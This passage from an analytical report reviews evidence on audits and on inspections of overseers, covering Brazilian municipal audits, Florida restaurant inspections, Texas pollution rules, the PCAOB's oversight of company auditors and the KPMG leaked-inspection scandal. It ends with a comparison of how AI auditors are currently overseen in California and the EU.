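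Mayors also seem to have learned from audits of their neighbours. An audit in a neighbouring municipality was associated with a 7.5% fall in corruption in places with a local AM radio station and a 10.4% fall in places with local television. There was no sign of an effect in places without local media. Avis and colleagues describe a mayor in the state of Maranhão whom police arrested in 2010 after an audit. According to an activist's blog, the mayor of a nearby municipality left in a small plane when the radio announced the news.

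These spillovers mean that the 7.9% figure probably understates the programme's effect, since many municipalities in the comparison group had already seen a neighbouring municipality audited.

Mayors had good reason to fear an audit. It made it about 20% (half a percentage point) more likely that the police would launch a corruption crackdown in the municipality or that a court would convict its mayor. The risk was still low, but a convicted mayor could not run for any office for at least five years. The increase was concentrated in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district.

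Avis and colleagues modelled how Brazilian mayors weigh legal and electoral risks. They attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences, and much less to fear of losing the next election. On Java, where prosecutions were rare, elections seem to have mattered more. In both Brazil and Indonesia, the auditors depended on others to impose penalties.

Other experiments in Latin America suggest that the threat of a check can deter officials. In one, which Avis and colleagues describe, the CGU told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, in a year's time (Zamboni and Litschig 2015). This raised each municipality's risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

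Circulating information on prices may help too. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied a crackdown on corruption in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires, which put the hospitals' buyers under scrutiny. As Avis and colleagues report, the prices that hospitals paid for standard supplies fell by 15% after the government began to circulate price information. But that information could have helped honest buyers find better deals, so the lower prices don't necessarily mean fewer bribes.

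The effects don't always last. Bobonis and colleagues (2015) found that in Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the improvement disappeared in later rounds. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors couldn't predict when the auditors would come. That may help explain why the effect in Brazil lasted until the next audit, which could come only after several more lotteries.

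### Who gets dismissed

Brazil's audits have had less obvious effects on the officials under the mayors. Ferrali and Kim (2021), in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, followed 276,303 senior officials in 1,121 municipalities from 2006 to 2015. They compared audited municipalities with those the CGU had not yet audited. Audits had no detectable effect on how many officials lost their jobs or resigned, even where auditors had found strong evidence of corruption.

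The only improvement was in how the most corrupt third of municipalities managed their work, such as whether they had formal procedures for recording contracts. Their score on an index of good practices rose by 2.2 percentage points, or about 5% of the average, and stayed higher for four or five years. The municipalities reported these practices themselves, so some of the improvement may not have happened.

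Brazilian law allows severe penalties for corrupt officials, including dismissal and prison. However, only the municipal government can dismiss them, not the CGU, and mayors have wide discretion over jobs, which they often use to reward supporters. Whether a corrupt official keeps his job may therefore depend on a mayor who gave it to him as a favour or who shared in the proceeds of the corruption. Mayors themselves answer to voters and to federal prosecutors they can't appoint.

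Ferrali and Kim estimate that the typical official earned 14% more than he or she would have in the private sector, so officials did have something to lose. This looks like the wage premium that Becker and Stigler recommended, but a premium can't deter corruption if none of the people who could take it away want to do so.

The audits may have worked despite the lack of dismissals. If the threat of an audit had already stopped officials from stealing, there would have been nobody to dismiss. Ferrali and Kim acknowledge that their data fit both a programme that deterred almost nobody and one that worked very well. A few extra dismissals would also be hard to detect, because about half of the officials left each year anyway, mostly around elections.

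Avis and colleagues counted corrupt acts in the municipality as a whole, whoever committed them, so these two studies don't show that mayors became more honest and their staff did not. A frightened mayor could have told his staff to stop taking kickbacks without dismissing any of them. Corruption would then have fallen while careers continued as before, which is what the two studies found.

Later versions of the research on officials reached a different result. In the summary of a talk, Ferrali (2022) reported that audits increased dismissals and slowed officials' careers. The dismissals fell more heavily on less educated officials without tenure, which suggested that the programme punished "the ones that are easiest to punish" rather than the most corrupt.

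The next version, the University of Lausanne's *Audits and Bureaucratic Corruption*, was more favourable to the audits. Its summary covers 15 years of audits and 1.1 million members of municipal cabinets. More of them left their jobs after an audit, especially members of the mayor's party and people whose pay was high compared with what they could earn elsewhere. A summary from AMSE (2024), the economics school at Aix-Marseille University, adds that the effect was strongest for people who had probably got their jobs through patronage. The researchers now take this as a sign that audits are fairly good at punishing corrupt officials.

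According to the Lausanne summary, the extra dismissals came mainly from mayors who were not allowed to run again. The researchers think these mayors were putting their affairs in order before leaving office. Mayors who still had to face the voters didn't respond this way, so voter pressure on mayors did not pass down to their staff. More officials also resigned, apparently because they had less to gain from staying and not because they expected dismissal.

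The claim that Brazil's audits discipline politicians more than career officials is thus weaker than it looked in 2021. The findings depend heavily on the period studied and on which officials the researchers count, and the later versions are available only as short summaries. It is safer to say that, after an audit, courts and voters could punish the mayor, while the mayor usually decided what happened to other officials.

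Audits may also have changed hiring. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) found that after an audit, municipalities hired more on merit and less on discretion, and needed fewer employees to provide the same level of services. These changes began right away and lasted four to five years.

### Restaurants in Florida

Official records are a poor guide to how firms respond to inspections, because the number of recorded violations depends on both the firm and the inspector.

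Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, used unannounced restaurant inspections in Florida between 2003 and 2010 to separate, at least partly, the inspector's effect on recorded violations from the restaurant's cleanliness. A restaurant has to decide how clean to keep its kitchen before it knows which inspector will come. If it expects its usual inspector and a different one comes, the kitchen will be as clean as it would have been for the usual one, so a longer list of violations must be due to the inspector.

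Inspectors on their first visit to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. The gap was larger if the previous inspector had visited the restaurant many times. Once an inspector had become a regular, each further visit reduced the number of reported violations by another 0.7% to 1.9%.

Part of the difference arose because inspectors vary in strictness and in what they care about. A restaurant can learn what its usual inspector looks for and neglect everything else. But new inspectors found more even when Jin and Lee allowed for this variation, and the two attribute the remaining difference to "fresher eyes".

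Bribery is an unlikely explanation. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861. That comes to about $14 per inspection, which gave restaurants hardly any reason to bribe an inspector for a clean report. A separate branch of the agency set the amount of each fine.

Florida's inspectors therefore seem to have become less thorough even though nobody bribed them and they had no client to please. Like some of the failures in Gujarat, this is closer to shirking than to collusion. Sending a new inspector has some of the benefits of a re-check, because the new inspector can find what the previous one missed. But inspectors in the study faced no penalty for overlooking something, so it can't show whether a penalty would have made them more careful. It also measured what inspectors reported, not how clean the restaurants became.

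### When one violation affects the owner's other plants

Environmental regulators in Texas try to make each inspection more effective by linking plants that have the same owner. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 of these plants, including dry cleaners and petrol stations, from 2012 to 2020. Texas scores each plant on its own record and each owner on the record of all its plants, so a violation at one petrol station can bring inspectors to the owner's other stations.

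This could reduce pollution in two ways. If careless managers tend to be careless everywhere, the regulator can use a violation at one plant to decide where to look next. The owner also has more to lose from a violation, since the consequences spread to the rest of the business. In the simple bribery model, this second effect raises k, the firm's loss when someone reports a violation, without raising the fine.

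The Texas data offer some support for both. When one plant committed violations, other plants under the same owner tended to as well, and a plant committed fewer violations when it was more likely to be inspected.

Leisten and Vreugdenhil then modelled how owners respond to the scores and simulated a budget increase large enough to raise plants' chance of inspection by an average of 10 percentage points. In the simulation, for owners with several plants, aiming the extra inspections at plants with bad records reduced the harm from pollution by 55.3% compared with allocating them without regard to the scores, and aiming them at owners with bad records reduced it by 76.2%.

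In the model, 67.5 percentage points of that 76.2% come from the stronger incentive for owners and only 8.7 from better information about where to look. The incentive depends on owners believing that the regulator will follow through. A regulator that announced the link but rarely acted on it could still use the information, but would lose much of the deterrence.

These figures come from simulations, not observed changes in pollution. "Harm" here means harm as the regulator appears to see it, which Leisten and Vreugdenhil inferred from how it divided inspections among industries. They report similar results with more direct measures of pollution.

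The simulations fit with the estimate from Gujarat that inspections achieve more when the regulator chooses the plants.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up the results and see which kind of audit had the largest effect. The table shows four of them.

| Study | Change in the chance of a check | What the people checked could lose | What the researchers measured | Result |
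|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads on Java | From 4% to about 100% | Standing in the village, re-election, future grants | Spending missing from roads | From 27.7% to 19.2% |
| Brazil, earlier audit | None, though mayors may have thought it was higher | Office and liberty | Number of corrupt acts | 7.9% lower |
| Brazil, advance warning | Up about 20 points | Office and liberty | Purchases involving waste or corruption | About 20% lower |
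| Texas (simulated) | Up 10 points on average | Fines, and more inspections at all the owner's plants | Harm from pollution, as the regulator sees it | 76.2% lower than with untargeted inspections |

The Texas study reports the largest figure, but it compares two ways of using the same extra inspections. The other studies compare more checking with less, or a past audit with no past audit.

The ranking of the others depends on the measure. Missing spending on Java fell by about 31% of its original level, while waste and corruption fell by 20% in the Brazilian municipalities that got a warning. But the risk of an audit rose by 96 percentage points on Java and by only 20 in Brazil, so the Brazilian warning had about three times the effect per point of extra risk. That calculation isn't reliable either, because the first few points may deter more than the last few.

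Audits also differed between the two countries. Brazilian auditors classified about 74% of the irregularities they found as corruption, whereas auditors on Java mostly found faulty paperwork. If auditors on Java could prove theft in only one in ten of the villages where it occurred, raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% would raise the chance of theft being caught from 0.4% to only 10%.

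The outcomes are hard to convert into one another. Avis and colleagues estimate that an earlier audit saved 355,000 reais per municipality each year. They start from 15 million reais in federal transfers, assume that corruption diverts 30% of it, and assume that a 7.9% fall in the number of corrupt acts cuts the amount stolen by 7.9%. If mayors gave up many small frauds and kept a few large ones, the saving would be smaller.

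Penalties differ at least as much. A Brazilian mayor risked prison, while a Florida restaurant could expect to pay $14. If restaurants ignored inspections, it might be because the fine was small, not because audits work less well on firms than on officials. In the laboratory too, the effect of changing penalties depended on how likely detection already was.

### What a fair comparison would require

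Governments already randomly check citizens and firms. Jin and Lee mention a study by Kleven and colleagues (2010) of how Danish taxpayers responded to random tax audits, and one by Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) that used random safety inspections of Californian workplaces. Researchers can use studies like these to establish whether direct audits work, but to compare direct audits with re-checks, they would need to randomise both among the same firms and their overseers.

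Olken randomised two kinds of monitoring, but both targeted the same village officials, so his experiment does not compare audits of officials with audits of citizens or firms. The two experiments in Gujarat come closer to that comparison, but the effect of re-checks cannot be isolated because the audit reform combined them with other changes.

A cleaner experiment might build on the Indonesian road programme, in which engineers and managers from outside the village already supervised every project. These supervisors would have to certify each road. In one group of subdistricts, the government could re-check a random share of the certificates and fine supervisors who had signed false ones. In a second, it could spend the same number of auditor days on the village teams and fine those that had stolen. A third group would get both kinds of audit, and a fourth neither.

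All four groups would need the same pay for supervisors, the same way of assigning them, and the same freedom for auditors to pick the most suspicious cases. The researchers could start with equal fines, but they would also need to vary them, because a supervisor may have much less money than the people who stole from the road project.

The researchers would have to measure the roads themselves, as Olken's engineers did, instead of relying on the certificates. They would also need to look for misconduct that neither check covered, such as giving jobs to relatives.

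Assigning whole subdistricts would be safer than assigning single villages, because news of an audit spreads. Olken did this for his audits, and the Brazilian results suggest that radio can spread a warning even further. The experiment should also run for several years, since a one-year study would have missed how the effect faded in Puerto Rico.

Finally, such an experiment would have to be large, because the difference between two reforms that work is usually smaller than the difference between one of them and no reform. Even Gujarat's 960 plants were too few, and halving the margin of error would take roughly four times as many.

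## What have inspections and fines done to the auditors of company accounts?

Financial auditing is the longest trial of checking overseers. A US regulator has inspected and fined the auditors of company accounts for more than two decades, whereas engineers in Gujarat re-checked pollution auditors for two years.

A company listed on an American exchange has to hire and pay an outside firm to audit its accounts. The auditor therefore has a reason to go easy on its client, as auditors of the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The profession regulated itself until 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to accounting frauds that destroyed the energy company Enron, the telecoms company WorldCom and Arthur Andersen, which had audited both. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a model for some proposals to oversee AI auditors.

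In 1977, about 25 years before the PCAOB was created, a Senate report recommended a similar body, but the auditing profession resisted, as PCAOB board member George Botic recounted in his 2026 speech *In the Arena*.

### How the PCAOB works

Audit firms must register with the PCAOB before auditing listed companies. The PCAOB inspects every year the firms that have more than about 100 such clients, and inspects the others at least once every three years. Only six firms are large enough for yearly inspections, according to George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). The "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) audit companies that make up about 80% of the market's value.

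Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, partly at random and partly by risk. They read the working papers to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion, but they don't repeat the whole audit. In 2024 they reviewed parts of 803 audits at 171 firms. They also examine how each firm controls the quality of its work.

Inspectors read the working papers, so they can catch an auditor that skipped a test even if the client's figure was correct. They would have more trouble catching one that did every test and then hid what it found, if the papers looked complete.

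The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection, including the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies. Criticisms of a firm's quality control are confidential at first, and the firm gets a chance to fix the problems.

A bad inspection report carries no fine. To punish a firm, the PCAOB has to bring a separate enforcement case, after which it can fine the firm, revoke its registration or bar individual auditors. For example, the PCAOB's *All Enforcement Updates* records that in July 2025 the board permanently revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, and barred the owner for life. In January 2025 the board fined a much larger firm, Baker Tilly US, $500,000 for poor quality control.

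The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can also punish auditors. It oversees the PCAOB and appoints the board's five members, no more than two of whom may be certified accountants. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on audit firms for its budget.

### What auditors do after an inspection

Every American firm that audits listed companies faces inspections, so researchers have no uninspected American firms to compare them with. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) instead compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB can inspect with those it cannot. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, but some governments have kept its inspectors out.

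Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business (going-concern opinions) and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls than auditors in countries that did not let inspectors in. Their clients also did less "earnings management" (using accounting choices to make profits look better). The two groups of auditors did not observably differ before inspections began, and the improvement appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. Some other change in the countries that let inspectors in could explain the improvement, but the similar starting points make that less likely.

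Inspections may also improve audits that the PCAOB has no power to examine. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' work in 55 countries for clients with no American listing. Audit quality improved after an auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of one. On Java, the threat of an audit seemed to be enough to reduce theft by village officials. The officials already knew that stealing was wrong, whereas an audit firm can learn from an inspection how to improve its methods.

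Researchers have used inspectors' reports to study American auditors. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2015, published in a journal in 2017), DeFond and Lennox looked at audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep mistakes and fraud out of its accounts, such as not letting the same employee both approve and send a payment. An auditor that finds a serious weakness in these controls must issue an adverse opinion.

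Adverse opinions on companies' internal controls became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. The PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of these controls in the 2010 inspections. DeFond and Lennox calculated how often inspectors criticised each firm's work on controls and checked whether the firm issued more adverse opinions afterwards. They compared each firm with itself over time and removed changes that affected all firms in the same year.

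Audit firms that received more criticism became stricter. The predicted chance that a client would get an adverse opinion was 2.0% after an inspection report with relatively few criticisms (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% after one with many (the 90th).

DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that auditors simply issued more adverse opinions out of fear, without doing better work. The extra adverse opinions tended to go to companies whose accounts for the same year contained serious misstatements. Inspectors also never criticised a firm in the sample for failing to issue an adverse opinion. They mostly criticised firms for inadequate testing, so issuing more adverse opinions wouldn't have satisfied them.

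Audit fees also rose after critical reports, which suggests that auditors did more work, though the increase was statistically significant only at firms with yearly inspections. The study provides less evidence about what would happen without inspections. A firm that had an unusually careless year might have improved the next year even without criticism.

Auditors' time records support the same conclusion. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* describes research by Daniel Aobdia using the PCAOB's inspection data. After inspectors found a serious deficiency in an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year, compared with audits that inspectors hadn't looked at. Partners, the most senior auditors, spent 20% more hours. Two years later, the client was less likely to have to correct its published accounts (a "restatement").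 The largest improvements came when inspectors had also criticised the firm's quality control.

Auditors have complained that inspectors mark them down for missing paperwork or for reasonable differences of opinion. But a firm would be unlikely to have its partners do a fifth more work if it only needed to improve its paperwork. The PCAOB also says its inspectors consider whether an omitted test was unnecessary before they report a deficiency.

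### What the measures leave out

Most of this evidence is about auditors, and it is harder to tell whether companies became more honest. Lower earnings management might mean that executives stopped trying to inflate profits, or that they tried just as often and the auditor made them correct the figures before publication. Investors benefit either way, but only the first would mean the companies had been deterred.

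Investors seem to trust a company's accounts more when its auditor is overseen. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, found that share prices responded more strongly to news about profits once the PCAOB had begun overseeing a company's auditor. Research by Nemit Shroff on the international inspections, as described by MIT Sloan, found that companies whose auditors came under additional oversight raised extra capital worth 0.5% of their assets and increased investment by 0.3% of assets. This helps companies that want investors to believe them, but it doesn't show that fewer companies cheated.

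Results from other countries are less clear. Amsterdam Business School's *How jurisdictions oversee auditors* (2026) summarises a study of oversight bodies around the world, using two decades of data. The researchers found some evidence that creating such a body improved audits, but the result depended on how they measured quality and on their statistical method. The evidence was mixed on whether audits were better where enforcement was stronger or where inspection findings were published.

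Nobody can observe audit quality directly. Botic, speaking for himself, said that the field still has no universally accepted definition of it. Researchers therefore count indicators such as restatements and going-concern opinions, all of which have weaknesses. For example, a company restates its accounts only if somebody discovers an error, so a country with lax auditors and a lax regulator could have very few restatements.

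None of these studies compares inspections of auditors with more direct checks on companies' accounts by the SEC. They support the claim that checking overseers makes them more careful, but they don't show that it is a better use of a regulator's time than investigating the companies.

### What an auditor has to lose

American audit firms don't seem to lose much business after an unfavourable inspection report. DeFond and Lennox cite research by Lennox and Pittman (2010) that found no significant loss of market share after one. In interviews by Johnson and colleagues (2015), auditors said their clients took little interest in the reports.

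The same interviews found that a bad inspection hurt the pay and promotion prospects of the auditors involved. Individual auditors can therefore have a lot to lose from a bad inspection even when clients don't care about it. As in Becker and Stigler's scheme, the deterrent is lost income, but here the audit firm imposes much of the loss.

Inspectors think public criticism matters too. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors from 20 countries, about 27% of the inspection staff at those countries' oversight boards. A large majority believed that auditors frequently changed their procedures in response to feedback. The inspectors thought auditors did so to avoid criticism in published reports and enforcement cases, although some thought auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about improving quality. Inspectors may overestimate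 how much good they do, but they see auditors' work more closely than most researchers can.

Auditors work harder on audits they expect to be inspected. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, studied large firms' inspections of their own audits. Audit teams could often predict these inspections, and they put extra effort into the audits that their firm later chose to inspect, which made a good rating more likely. There was some evidence that the accounts also improved in those years. But a firm that judged all its work by the inspected audits would overrate its quality.

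### What fines add

Inspections can improve an auditor's work through advice, embarrassment or fear of a penalty. To isolate the deterrent effect of penalties, *Does Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Regulatory Enforcement Deter Low-Quality Audits?* (Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang, 2023) looks at auditors who had not been punished themselves. It tests whether their clients had fewer restatements after news of PCAOB enforcement actions against other auditors, using every action from 2005 to 2015.

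The study found no general deterrence across the profession. But small firms improved after the PCAOB punished another small firm in the same metropolitan area, and offices of large firms improved after it punished another office of their own firm. Walker's account of the study in *On Closer Inspection* explains that responses were stronger when a case got more press coverage. Local news coverage had also mattered in Brazil.

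In *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement*, Guo studied penalties against audit firms whose staff had cheated on exams. The firms then put more effort into their audits and charged higher fees, and some clients left. Other auditors in the same country also improved, but foreign members of the same international network did not. These networks consist of separate national firms that share a brand, and a regulator in one country usually can't punish a firm in another, so the foreign members probably had less reason to worry.

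The fines in the 2005–2015 study were small by later standards. The PCAOB imposed $112 million in penalties in its first 21 years of enforcement, and 75% of that came in the three and a half years under Erica Williams, who chaired the board until July 2025 (Forman and Karageorge, 2026, *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*, a report by the consultancy Brattle). The 2005–2015 study shows how modest fines and occasional bans affected other auditors, but it can't show whether the larger recent fines deter more.

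Firms pay most of the penalties, rather than the people who did the audits. In 2025, individuals paid about $0.5 million of the $17.9 million in penalties that the PCAOB and the SEC imposed. The median PCAOB fine was about $180,000 for a firm and $30,000 for a person. Individuals probably fear losing the right to audit listed companies more than they fear the fine, but there is little research on this. Mowchan told Walker that he would next like to study how individual partners respond to sanctions.

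### Exits, fees and defensive work

Some auditors responded to the new regime by leaving the market. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) counted more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients that left after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, the auditors that left were worse than those that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided the old peer reviews or broken PCAOB rules, and those that were reviewed had worse results. Their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor.

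Unlike in Gujarat, part of the improvement came from replacing weak auditors. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many things at once, so the exits can't be attributed to the PCAOB alone. Researchers have also disagreed about how much the exits improved audit quality.

When auditors leave the market, companies have fewer to choose from. The market for auditing large companies is already so concentrated that the PCAOB would find it hard to revoke a Big Four firm's registration, the most severe penalty it has. A large share of American companies would have to look for a new auditor at the same time, and only three other firms are of comparable size. The PCAOB can credibly threaten to close a small firm, but a very large one mostly risks fines and the loss of individual partners.

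More careful audits also cost more, and clients pay at least part of the extra cost through higher fees. Fees didn't rise significantly at the smaller audit firms that DeFond and Lennox studied, possibly in part because some companies didn't want to pay more.

Fear of inspectors can also make auditors choose methods that are easy to defend. Auditors are often reluctant to rely on data analytics, which can examine all of a client's transactions instead of a sample. Cao, Duh and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with Big Four auditors and concluded that a major reason is that auditors expect inspectors to second-guess the evidence. Botic said in his speech that the PCAOB doesn't want its rules to hold back useful technology, and he asked researchers to report any rules that did.

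Inspections also haven't removed auditors' reason to please their clients. Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) describes an inquiry into KPMG by Democrats on a Senate subcommittee. KPMG had given Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit shortly before the bank failed in 2023. While the bank was considering a change of auditor, its chief executive urged KPMG to sponsor a cycling team that the bank supported. KPMG said it would consider the idea, but the talks never reached a conclusion. KPMG defended its work and told Senate staff that judging a client's business strategy wasn't the auditor's job.

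The Democrats recommended making companies change auditors periodically. The creation of the PCAOB added a second check, but companies still paid their own auditors, unlike under the Gujarat reform.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

The PCAOB's inspections work partly because a firm doesn't know which audits inspectors will choose. Between about 2015 and 2017, some senior people at KPMG found out in advance which of the firm's audits would be inspected.

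KPMG had done badly in inspections for several years. It recruited staff from the PCAOB, including a former inspections leader who joined in 2015. Prosecutors said she had passed confidential information to KPMG before she left the PCAOB and then got more from a former colleague still working there, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*. Some of the leakers wanted jobs at KPMG, according to Debevoise's (2019) summary of the SEC's order.

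Auditors at KPMG used the lists to identify finished audits that the PCAOB was about to inspect, then revised the working papers. The firm's inspection results improved substantially, according to Moreno's *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data*. KPMG itself uncovered the scheme in 2017.

This was collusion between an overseer and the people re-checking it, in exchange for jobs instead of cash, as Tirole would have expected. If inspectors normally examine one audit in ten (an invented figure), every audit team faces a 10% risk as long as the firm doesn't know which audits will be chosen. Once the firm has the list of chosen audits, it can repair those and neglect the rest, so the PCAOB's inspectors could report honestly on what they examined and still publish a misleading result.

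The penalties at first looked severe. The SEC charged six accountants in January 2018 (SEC, *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018). In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). All six accountants were convicted of federal fraud, some after pleading guilty. One former KPMG partner was sentenced to a year and a day in prison (Treasury & Risk, *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets a Year and a Day in Prison*, 2019).

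By March 2024, courts had thrown out all six criminal convictions. The federal fraud charges required the defendants to have taken property. After a court ruled in a separate case that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans wasn't property, prosecutors conceded that the inspection lists weren't either, as the law firm King & Spalding explains.

Other penalties remained in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). KPMG had paid its $50 million penalty. The SEC had barred all six from appearing before it, which shuts an accountant out of work on listed companies, and most of them lost or gave up their licences. A former vice chair of KPMG paid $100,000 for failing to stop the scheme. The SEC dropped further proceedings against two of the six because of a problem with how it handled files, and the same problem ended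 42 cases in total.

KPMG moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice and added independent directors to its governing board. The PCAOB tightened its data security and set up an ethics tip line. These changes address the leak, but the PCAOB still has to recruit people who understand auditing. Many of them work for the large firms, which can also offer jobs to the PCAOB's inspectors.

The $50 million penalty also covered cheating on training exams. KPMG staff had shared answers and changed the scores needed to pass. The SEC had ordered some of this training as part of an earlier penalty. The SEC (2020) later charged three former partners over the exams and their conduct during the investigation. A penalty that requires training needs its own check, because staff may otherwise pass without learning the material.

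### The fall in enforcement in 2025

Forman and Karageorge counted 39 new enforcement actions against auditors by American regulators (the PCAOB and the SEC) in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024.

| | Average, 2018–2021 | Average, 2022–2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB actions | 23 | 46 | 51 | 37 |
| SEC actions | 15 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Penalties, both regulators | $20.5 million | $74.1 million | $52.2 million | $17.9 million |

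The PCAOB's enforcement in 2025 looks ordinary compared with 2018–2021. It looks low compared with 2024 because Williams, the PCAOB's chair, had pursued auditors much more aggressively than her predecessors. The PCAOB brought 31 of the year's 37 actions, and imposed 98% of its penalties, before July 22, when Williams resigned at the request of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins. At that pace, it would have brought about 56 actions that year. In the more than five months after she left, it brought six, with penalties totaling roughly $350,000.

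Politics explains some of this. In the spring, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. A 43-day government shutdown in the autumn delayed the appointment of new board members and slowed enforcement. Under acting chair Botic, the PCAOB cut the enforcement division's 2026 budget by 15% and replaced "enforcement" with "promoting transparency in the audit process" in its list of three ways to protect investors. In his speech a few months later, Botic again called enforcement one of the PCAOB's three pillars.

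The regulators present the change as a better choice of cases. Atkins wants the SEC to concentrate on fraud and on cases where investors have suffered serious harm. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement director, Margaret Ryan, said she cared more about the "quality and impact" of cases than about their number. The argument has some merit, because more than a third of the PCAOB's actions in 2022–2024 came from "sweeps", which looked for the same violation at many firms at once. These violations included failures to file a form about who had worked on an audit. Dropping such cases would lower the count without necessarily letting off the worst auditors.

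Large settlements also distort the penalty totals. In 2025 no settlement reached $10 million, and one as large as KPMG's would have almost quadrupled the year's total.

The number of cases probably fell because auditors became less likely to be punished, since their behaviour is unlikely to have improved in the week Williams left. It is too early to know whether auditors have responded to the lower risk, because bad audits often come to light only years later, when companies restate their accounts or fail. Forman and Karageorge expected PCAOB actions in 2026 to fall to about their 2018–2021 level, and Ho adds that penalties could drop by 85%.

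### Are the latest inspection results too good?

On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined, down from 20% in the 2024 inspections and 26% in each of the two years before. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, argued in September that the improvement was implausible. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. With about 64 inspected audits at each firm, the difference between that and the reported rate is roughly 15 to 23 audits across the Big Four. He put the odds that chance alone explained the overall fall at 1 in 14,000, based on a calculation that an AI model made at his request and he then checked.

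That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but is little help in judging the others. It also treats the inspected audits as random samples, although inspectors choose many of them by risk. If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, or judged the same audits more leniently, the rate would have dropped without any change in the auditors' work or any interference from above.

Kramer suspects interference partly because of the dates on the reports. The previous year, the reports on the Big Four firms all carried the same date in February and came out in March. This time the reports on KPMG and Deloitte were dated May 21, PricewaterhouseCoopers June 12 and Ernst & Young July 22. A firm can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final findings. He thinks the dates most likely differ because one or more firms challenged their findings and the board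 removed some of them.

Kramer considers SEC intervention less likely, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report during an SEC review, and none appeared. He also notes that the PCAOB's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for Ernst & Young, the firm with the steepest fall, and says they should confirm that they stayed out of any challenge it made. He has no direct evidence that anyone removed a finding, and he admits that his argument relies on one speculation after another.

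There is a reasonable case on the other side. The Big Four had already improved in the 2024 inspections, before the change of leadership, and a PCAOB staff study had analysed the improvement. Botic has said that audit quality has risen dramatically over twenty years and that inspections were a defining factor. He used to run the inspection programme, and another board member came from the PCAOB's senior staff, so both had reason to defend the inspectors' work when approving these reports. If the board did remove findings, it may have agreed with auditors who had long complained that inspectors treated differences of judgement as failures.

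The PCAOB published a press release and a staff study alongside the good results in 2025, but Kramer found no similar explanation for the much better results in 2026. The law keeps most of the inspection process confidential, so the PCAOB might not be able to explain those results in detail, but it could still say whether it changed how it selected audits.

The law doesn't stop audit firms from sharing draft findings with clients, so a company's audit committee (the directors who deal with its auditor) can ask to see them. Kramer suggests Congress could demand them too. Comparing the drafts with the published reports would show whether the board removed findings, but someone would still have to judge whether the removed findings were right.

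## What can happen today to an AI auditor or regulator that fails?

No body oversees AI auditors as the PCAOB oversees financial auditors. As of November 2026, an evaluator that files a false report on an AI system mostly risks its reputation and its next contract. California will soon have a register of AI auditors and the power to remove them from it, and the European Union can fine the notified bodies that certify some high-risk products. Neither system requires anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests, as engineers did in Gujarat.

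| | Who chooses and pays the overseer | Who can re-check its work | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's registered auditors (AB 1405) | Usually the company it audits | A state agency, after a complaint | Its registration |
| California's IVOs (SB 813) | Usually the company it audits | The same agency, under procedures due in 2027 | Its designation |
| The EU's notified bodies | The company whose product it assesses | National authorities and the European Commission | Its designation, plus a fine |
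| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | Nobody has a legal duty to | The client |
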